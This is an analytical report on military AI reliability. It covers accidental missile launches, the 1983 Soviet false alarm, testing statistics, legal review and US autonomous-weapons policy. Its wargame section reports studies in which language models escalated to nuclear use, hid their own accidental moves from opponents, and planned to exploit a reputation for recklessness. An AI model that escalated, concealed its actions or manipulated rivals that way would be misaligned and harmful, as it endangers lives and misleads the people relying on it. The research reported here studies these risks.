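Whether the second government waits depends heavily on how it explains the shot. Suppose there are only two possible explanations, a deliberate attack or a misfire, and they can't both be true. On a tense morning, the government puts the chance of a deliberate attack that day at 5% and the chance of a misfire that would look the same at 1%. The remaining 94% is the chance of no shot. Once a shot is fired, the government can rule that out, and the probability that the shot was deliberate becomes 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83%.

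In calm times, the government might put the chance of a deliberate attack at only 0.1% and the chance of a misfire still at 1%. The probability that the same shot was deliberate is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. The weapon, the fault and the damage are identical in both cases, so whether the shot looks like a probable accident or a probable attack depends on what the government believed beforehand.

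This calculation assumes that every deliberate attack would look like the single shot the government saw, but often it would not, because an attacker who wants a war has little reason to stop at one shot. Let *a* be the chance of a deliberate attack, *s* the share of such attacks that would look like what happened, and *m* the chance of a misfire that would look like it. The probability that the shot was deliberate is *as* / (*as* + *m*). If only one in ten deliberate attacks would begin with a single shot, the probability of intent in a crisis falls from 83% to 33%.

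| Situation | Deliberate attack (*a*) | Misfire (*m*) | Probability of intent if *s* = 1 | Probability of intent if *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Crisis | 5% | 1% | 83% | 33% |
| Crisis, misfires common | 5% | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Crisis, misfires rare | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 83% |

A rival with unreliable weapons therefore gets more benefit of the doubt. Reliable weapons are still safer, because cutting misfires from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine accidents in ten. That easily outweighs the rise from 83% to 98% in the apparent probability that each remaining accident was deliberate. But a state that advertises its weapons as nearly infallible and keeps their failures secret encourages rivals to treat any accident as an attack.

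The inputs are invented, and no government can measure the chance of an attack today. The chance of a misfire probably rises in a crisis, because more weapons are out on alert. If it were 3% instead of 1%, the probability of intent would fall from 83% to about 63%. The two explanations leave out mixed cases, such as an officer exceeding orders or a third party tampering with the boat. Even at 83%, it would be unclear what to do, because retaliation would have a one in six chance of being for an accident. But a government that fears losing its own missiles if it waits may act on a much lower probability.

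### India's accidental missile

The closest real case, which involved no AI, occurred on the evening of 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), it was very likely a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound. It spent less than four minutes over Pakistan before crashing near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but injured nobody. It seems to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not stop it.

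Pakistani officials said that India did not use the military hotline between the two countries. India's first public statement came two days later. In the meantime, Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert, which lasted until 14 March. Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that Pakistan did not fire back.

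Several clues made an attack look unlikely. South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* notes that India had launched one missile rather than several or dozens, and that there were no matching troop movements or intercepted "chatter". These clues make *s* small in the formula, and the political background makes *a* small as well. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, a new ceasefire was holding, and each country was preoccupied with a different border. FAS argues that the same accident during the 2019 Balakot crisis between the two countries could have been very dangerous.

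India first blamed the launch on a technical malfunction. According to Janes (2022), its inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them. FAS points out that India had a commercial reason to prefer the second explanation, because it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. On the night of the launch, Pakistan could not have known whether a person or a component was at fault. It may not even have known where the missile came from, since its radar first detected it about 175 kilometres from the likely launch site.

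The most reassuring sign that a launch was accidental is that only one missile was fired, because one crew's mistake is likely to launch only one. A software fault in every launcher of a regiment could launch dozens, and an observer would reasonably take that for a planned attack.

### The false alarm of 1983

People have sometimes stopped a machine's error from escalating. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings, judged the alarm false.

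The likely cause, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), was sunlight that high clouds over an American missile field in Montana reflected into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were designed to detect the hot gases of a rocket. The satellite, the sun and the missile field had lined up. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year.

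Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, which is an argument about *s*. Relations with the United States were very bad that autumn, so he could not rule out an attack, but one that small made no sense to him. The computer's classification of the signal did not take into account how wars begin. Petrov also had time to think, because the system only reported launches and could not respond to them. Soviet ground radars would have given leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to about 30.

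Accounts that credit Petrov alone with saving the world overstate his role. Any of the several levels of command above him could have recognised the mistake. Soviet forces also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so satellite data alone would very probably not have led to a launch. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it would have failed against a small, real first strike, and a different fault might have shown five hundred missiles instead of five.

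A single success like Petrov's does not show how often human delay works. People also made the decision when a Patriot crew destroyed the British Tornado in 2003, but they had about a minute, and they fired. Petrov had more time and could draw on knowledge that did not come from the machine. A person who has neither may do little more than approve the machine's output. According to Forden and colleagues, the authorities investigated Petrov afterwards, and he believed that they wanted to make him the scapegoat for flawed equipment. An officer who expects that treatment may be less willing to doubt the next alarm.

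### Language models in simulated crises

Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. The first wargame studies, from 2024, used models that are now long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises one in which five models, including GPT-4, played military or foreign-policy leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. In another, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

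*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

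The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession to the opponent, and no model chose any of them.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to these differences.

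The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe. Only the model affected learned that the change was unintended. Such accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted the models to consider signalling them, but no model told its opponent, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent's announcements were unreliable and attributed this to the opponent's escalatory character, when it was a sign of the accident. Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it.

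This is the experiment's most relevant finding for malfunctions. As in the reef story, the owner stayed silent and the rival was suspicious, but here models played both governments. However, silence carried little penalty in this setting, and a model could only have claimed that its move was an accident, without logs or wreckage as evidence.

The accident rule also distorts some of the headline results. In two of the three cases where a side reached all-out nuclear war, the rule had pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the totals for counting these cases as the model's own behaviour. The criticism is fair, although Payne's text does state that only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2's own choices, an expanded nuclear campaign and a final nuclear warning, were not mild either.

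The scoring is a bigger problem. Territory moved towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalating gained territory. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the game's rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* used single questions instead of long games. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation question offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising. In some versions, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was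 at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers. ERNIE had the lowest share and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude never chose it.

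The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The added sentences about survival and a strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

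Nuclear use appeared in 95% of games but in under 2% of answers partly because each game involved many decisions. An average game in Payne's experiment had about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the models and the way each crisis built up.

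The language of a prompt can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a crisis against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a side that was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

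The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. An instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt gave 37%. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and launching guaranteed victory in every scenario, so the high rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, though the difference between languages is harder to dismiss.

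All three experiments included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare their set-ups.

| Experiment | Situation | Choices available | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Long game against another model | 30 actions | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Long game against another model | 30 actions | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question | 5 options | Under 2% of answers |
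| Touchent | Single move, no possible retaliation | 11 levels of pressure | 93% to 100% of answers |

A model with one fixed tendency to escalate would not produce such a spread. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that much of the escalation comes from the goals written into a game. In their own wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out,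 which seems well worth doing.

### Whether a game resembles a command post

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames between AI models provide data only about the models. Wargames normally study how people decide under pressure, and people still run nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie also offer a simple explanation for the models' escalation. The published literature on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these texts, while officials' private doubts mostly stay unpublished.

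A wargame that set an AI-run Russian side against NATO defence attachés also showed a gap between a model and a real leadership. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary*, the AI put realistic pressure on the human players but represented leaders' psychology and friction within institutions poorly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises the further objection that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

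League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but they argue that people and AI will plausibly make future decisions together, so a state's decisions will depend partly on what the AI advises and whether people accept it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence which assessments and options reach those humans. General-purpose models already run inside Maven, the American targeting platform, which is removed from nuclear command but could easily play a part in a border incident.

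The objection is right that nobody should read the escalation rates as forecasts of war. The variation in answers between runs is more likely to carry over to real crises. An officer who asks a model for advice during a crisis will usually see one answer, with no sign that four more runs would have given different ones. An officer inclined to trust the model could mistake a chance result for a considered judgement. How often that would change a decision is unknown. These experiments, in which models played both sides or answered alone, did not measure it, and Jensen and colleagues name it as a subject for future research.

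### How AI could steady a crisis

There is a serious case that AI would make crises safer. People caused India's missile accident, and people are prone to fear, fatigue and pride. CNAS notes that AI agents are free of fear and the urge to stick with a failing commitment, and that AI used for intelligence could make it much easier to judge a rival's forces. Better information could prevent miscalculation and some conflicts. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to affect how much escalation they fear. This is mildly reassuring about arms competition but does not address malfunctions.

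The simulations give this view some support. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's open-ended games, the crisis lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. In another game, intelligence reports warned Claude of an imminent nuclear attack. Claude held back, pointing out that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could itself provoke war. This is close to what one would want from an adviser, but the caution did not last, and Claude later won the same game by escalating step by step.

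Calm is also not enough if the information is wrong. In 1983, an automated warning system, which could not panic, still reported five missiles that did not exist. AI seems most likely to help by checking an alarm against other evidence, for instance by searching satellite images for the troop movements that would accompany a real attack. In the crisis example, if that search cut the odds that a lone shot was part of an attack by a factor of ten, the probability of intent would fall from 83% to 33%.

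Such a check, like the Patriot crew's IFF challenge, adds little if it relies on whatever raised the alarm. The Soviet Union seems to have learned this from Petrov's alarm. A year later, it apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that it always had two views of the American missile fields, at least one of them free of reflections.

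## Testing, legal review and limits on use

Any state can do a good deal to make its own AI systems more predictable without other states' agreement. The Soviet Union, for example, needed no one's agreement to add a second view of the American missile fields. A state can specify what an AI system is for, test it, check that using it would be lawful, restrict its missions, train its operators, monitor it in service, and repeat the checks when something changes.

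A test result means little unless the system's use is specified. Nobody can test whether software "recognises tanks" in general. If the specification is four named types of tank, by day, in open country, at up to 1,500 metres, against an enemy with nets and decoys, testers know which trials to run and a commander can see when a mission falls outside the tested conditions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses.

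General-purpose models fit this requirement poorly, because much of their appeal is that nobody has to decide in advance what they will be used for. An armed force can approve a model for summarising maintenance reports, but when two million people use GenAI.mil in a week, some will ask for things that nobody tested.

### What engineers can measure

The words "reliable", "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable" recur in test standards and in the Geneva treaty talks, where diplomats have argued over them. Engineers use them in fairly narrow senses.

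The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Testers measure it as a failure rate. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. A recognition system can therefore be reliable in forests but not robust, because it performs poorly elsewhere.

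Testing also requires a definition of failure. Wood points out that a weapon may strike less reliably because its designers built in features to spare civilians. If testers count every withheld shot as a failure, developers will remove that restraint.

Predictability is how well people who know the system can forecast what it will do. Testers can measure it by asking these people to write down forecasts before each trial and counting how many come true. Testers can also repeat identical inputs and see how often the output changes. A recogniser that always fails in fog is unreliable in those conditions but predictable, so a commander can plan for that failure. Conversely, a loitering munition might nearly always hit a real tank but still be unpredictable, because nobody can forecast which tank it will hit or when.

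Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct what the system did and how its developers built it. One measure is the share of the system's past decisions that investigators can reconstruct from stored sensor data, operators' commands and the software version. A drone that carries no data link and explodes on its target will usually score badly, because the explosion destroys the data stored on board.

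Explainability is the ability to give a reason that a person can understand for a particular output. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because an explanation can be clear but wrong. If the software attributes a "tank" label to the gun barrel, testers can hide the barrel in the image and see whether the label changes. They can also give explanations to half of a group of operators and check whether that half catches more planted errors than the other half.

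Before a launch, reliability and predictability matter most. The British inquiry explained in detail why the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile, but that explanation helped later crews more than it could have helped the crew that had a minute to decide whether to fire.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each use, independent of its other uses. Its chance of completing *n* trials without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 trials without failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

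| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound still allows at 340 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 32 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every three days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a month |

The figure of 340 a day is the average number of targets American forces struck in the Iran campaign. The last column gives the worst rate consistent with the trial results. The real system may be much better, and it has to be much better to be likely to pass. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often still has a one in four chance of failing at least once in those trials.

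A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. Repeatedly fixing the apparent fault and restarting the count from zero weakens the evidence. If the fixes have no effect, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of completing 300 trials in a row without a failure at least once in ten attempts.

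The vehicle recogniser described earlier needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% on a mostly civilian road. To show that it had reached this level, its developers would need to run about 7,500 civilian vehicles past it without a false alarm. Browne and Bailey expect that safety-critical AI may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which takes time and money.

### When the bound stops applying

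The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If testers run 300 trials over ten days and each day's weather decides every result that day, they have only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

Conditions of use can differ widely from test conditions. For example, a recogniser might never fail in clear air but fail half the time in fog. If only 3 of its 300 trials took place in fog, it would have a one in eight chance of passing all 300. If it passed and was then used on a coast where half the days are foggy, it would fail in a quarter of its uses, even though the tests appeared to show a failure rate below 1%. That bound was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the mix of conditions at the test range.

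Testers can establish a separate bound for each set of conditions, but the number of trials grows quickly. Ten kinds of weather, ten kinds of target and three kinds of decoy make 300 combinations, and 300 trials of each would make 90,000. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but a simulator only includes what its designers thought of. A simulator that left out sunlight reflecting off high clouds would not have revealed the flaw that caused the Soviet warning satellite's false alarm in 1983.

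An enemy will deliberately look for combinations of conditions that testers missed. Randomly chosen trials do not put a bound on how often a system fails when someone is choosing its inputs to make it fail. To test for such failures, armed forces need specialists who try to defeat the system, but if the specialists find none, that result partly reflects their skill.

After an update, earlier trials no longer support a bound on the system's failure rate, because those trials tested different software. Rerunning the old tests on the new version takes little effort and catches some regressions. But if developers used those tests to tune the update, a good score is weaker evidence than it was for the original version.

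### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

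The article lets each state decide how to conduct its reviews. It does not require a state to disclose its reviews to anyone, and the reviewers normally work for the government that wants the weapon.

Legal reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at military objectives. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon the answer depends on how often it misclassifies things in a particular place, so reviewers need the test data and have to understand its limits. They can give a conditional answer because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers weapons whose use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". For example, they might approve an anti-ship weapon for the open sea but reject it for a busy harbour.

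Software usually changes more after its legal review than a rifle does. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not define when a modified weapon becomes new. If a supplier updates a targeting model every month, a strict reading requires twelve reviews a year, while a loose one could mean that the version lawyers approved left service long ago. Weapons that keep learning in the field are harder to review, because two copies can differ and no lawyer has reviewed either in its current state.

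One option is to forbid learning in the field and approve only fixed versions. Another is for reviewers to approve a range of changes in advance, with tests that every new version must pass. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a new review when substantial differences in a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the scope of its approval. Including countermeasures is sensible because new enemy decoys can then trigger a review of a weapon that has not itself changed. But officials must first notice the decoys and then agree that the difference is substantial.

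### Restricting the mission

Testing and redesign can lower a failure rate, while limits on a mission reduce the harm that a given failure rate can cause. If an armed drone watches a road that carries 200 civilian vehicles an hour, and its software wrongly flags 2% of them, it will raise about two false alarms in half an hour and 40 in ten hours. A cap on engagements that allows the drone to fire only once would limit it to at most one wrong strike, even if the testers badly underestimated the error rate.

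A limit on area can keep the weapon away from towns, where few vehicles are military and a larger share of its detections are therefore false alarms. A limit on target type works best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. Narrower target profiles can miss real threats. The "much tauter" criteria that the British inquiry wanted for the Patriot might have let a real but unusual missile through.

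Limits on how long a weapon may operate keep the situation close to the one the commander judged. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses American policy, which allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to attack a specific group of targets an operator has selected, such as a formation of tanks. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that its reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, or who would be responsible for a mistake.

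Some of these restrictions exist only in procedures. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though operators still make the final decision. The drones' owner could drop that restriction in a war without building anything new. Engineers can build other limits into the weapon, such as a timer or a geographical boundary. A timer is simple and hard to interfere with, but a boundary depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, so an enemy can move it by sending false satellite-navigation signals.

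Directive 3000.09 also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A remote shut-off needs a working radio link, but jamming is one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia carried no antennas, so nobody could have called them back. A weapon can instead be designed to stop unless it receives fresh permission, but then an enemy can disarm it by jamming the signal. A safe stop is also hard to define for a drone carrying explosives over a city. And someone has to recognise the fault in time, which may not happen until after the first wrong strike.

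The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in mid-battle. But it also means that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery has to persuade the military to act.

### Operators and monitoring

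Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. Crews also need practice at catching errors. Trainers can plant wrong classifications in exercises and count how many the crew notices. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and the crew catches nine errors in ten, errors get through in 0.1% of cases. If the crew approves everything, errors get through in 1% of cases, and a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference. Browne and Bailey want confidence in a system to be based on tests that include its operators.

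Monitoring can show fairly quickly that a test result no longer holds. If a system's failure rate is 1%, the chance of five or more failures in its first hundred uses is only about 1 in 300, so a unit that sees five has good reason to stop and investigate.

A unit can monitor a system's failures only if it recognises them. If a drone destroys a civilian van and its software records a military truck, the strike is counted as a success and the system's recorded performance improves. Monitoring therefore needs evidence from outside the system, such as later imagery or reports from people on the ground. It also needs operators to report near misses, and Petrov's treatment suggests that their willingness to do so depends on what happens to those who do.

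### Directive 3000.09 and its pending replacement

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. According to Just Security, American diplomats described this phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

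Realistic tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

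The exceptions to senior review are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, and target objects and not people. A Patriot battery would probably not need senior review today, although it would still need ordinary testing. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed craft or any system that is not a weapon.

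That last exclusion appears to apply to decision-support systems such as Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House draft that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for software that recommends targets or materially influences the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not cover the CIA either, despite the agency's history of armed drone strikes.

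It is hard to know what the senior review has achieved. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through it or would do so, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped one. Congress has made waivers of the directive a little more visible through section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which sets notification requirements for them. The AI law database AGORA reproduces the section as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

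The directive may soon change, because President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would offset the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears to have published no replacement by early December. This leaves the 2023 version as the latest public text, though an unpublished revision could exist.

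A Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the next defence act would put the review process into law. It would require ways for people to intervene or terminate an attack, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository seems especially useful because rare failures are hard to see within a single unit or programme. The draft would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

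### Shared standards

If each state writes its own tests, "tested" means something different in each country, and sometimes in each programme. Proposals for common standards differ mainly in what they would standardise.

The Pentagon already rates new technology on a scale of readiness levels, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operation). Browne and Bailey argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in a realistic setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five criteria:

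- alignment with the commander's goals and rules
- justified confidence from testing
- governance, including version control and plans for monitoring
- data readiness
- human readiness, which covers training and procedures

A system would have to reach a minimum under each of the five headings, so excellent accuracy could not make up for untrained operators. This is an improvement over a single score, but the scheme sets no numerical thresholds, and by its own account, deciding what is "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. Two armed forces could therefore use the same headings and accept very different weapons.

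The 2026 US defence act requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Certification would go further, since an authority would vouch that a particular version met a stated standard for a stated use. The statistics above suggest that a certificate should give the version, the conditions, the number of trials and the date of the next review. Existing international documents are much less specific. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI include reliability, explainability and traceability, but set no failure rates. Auditors can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, a civilian standard from 2023, but they assess how it manages AI, not how often a given weapon misidentifies civilian vehicles. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because a state is unlikely to tell a foreign certifier the conditions in which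 its weapons fail.

Shared scenarios avoid some of that difficulty. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, gives states scenarios set on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, produced it in 2026 after consulting military, technical and legal experts. Government lawyers and officers can apply their own doctrine to a scenario and vary its details. They might use the scenarios to examine technical requirements, train legal advisers or support a national legal review.

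The compendium deliberately gives no legal answers. Earlier UNIDIR research had found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from much older disagreements about IHL, and that states were not ready to settle on one interpretation but were more interested in practical compliance measures. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the same scenario and identify where they disagree, without revealing anything about their weapons. However, discussing a scenario is a poor substitute for testing the weapon itself. If lawyers assume without testing that a recogniser works in rain, their conclusion may not apply to the real system.

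### Whether careful testing helps the less careful

The usual objection to testing, legal review and limits on use is that rivals will not adopt them. The White House memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI, while competitors deployed theirs with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon is under considerable pressure to move quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 commits the Pentagon to giving its planned Autonomous Warfare Command an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

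The objection has some merit. Thirty thousand trials take time, and soldiers may die because a weapon they need is still being tested. Test results also go out of date. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a recogniser that passed a year-long test programme may perform worse than one that engineers retrained last week and barely tested.

It is much less convincing as an account of what has held the United States back. If nobody had triggered the full senior review by 2022, the review can hardly have delayed many weapons in its first decade, though fear of it may have put off a few developers. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision would help developers because it clarified the procedure and added no major new limits. The Senate committee also appears to see no contradiction between requiring tests and encouraging use, since its draft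 adds test requirements and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

Poor testing can also harm the military that uses the weapons. American Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, and in 2025 Navy personnel spent a night towing idle drone boats. A rival that skips tests gets weapons sooner, but some of them will fail, and a capable opponent will look for ways to make more of them fail. Whether the rival gains an overall advantage depends on how unreliable its untested weapons are, which nobody has measured.

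Armed forces can also deploy a system before it is fully tested, under limits that reflect how much testing it has had. A drone that has completed 300 trials without problems could be used at the front with one munition, for missions of 20 minutes, over ground that civilians have left. Its commanders could allow longer missions and wider areas as the trials accumulate. The limits would give up some capability, but far less than not deploying the drone. The harder problem is keeping to them when a battle is going badly, particularly if only a setting that the unit can change enforces them.

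## What governments and AI developers tell each other about system behaviour

A commander can keep a system within its tested conditions only if they know what those conditions were. When an armed force buys a commercial model, much of that knowledge stays with the company that built it, and the company usually knows very little about the missions the model will be used for.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its language model tends to drop words like "possibly" and "unconfirmed" when it shortens a text. An integrator builds the model into an intelligence tool and limits summaries to 100 words because officers complain about long ones. An armed force then uses the summaries to choose which buildings to examine as possible targets. Each has acted reasonably, but the targeting officer reads that a building is a weapons store when one informant only thought it might be. Predicting that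 mistake would have required combining what the developer knew about the dropped words, what the integrator knew about the word limit, and what the armed force knew about how the summaries would be used.

Lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have made public how this division of knowledge works for one model. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic delivered the model to the department or a prime contractor and could not see users' prompts. A monitor gave the prompts risk scores, which Anthropic could not see either. Anthropic would therefore learn of a problem with the model only if a user or contractor reported it.

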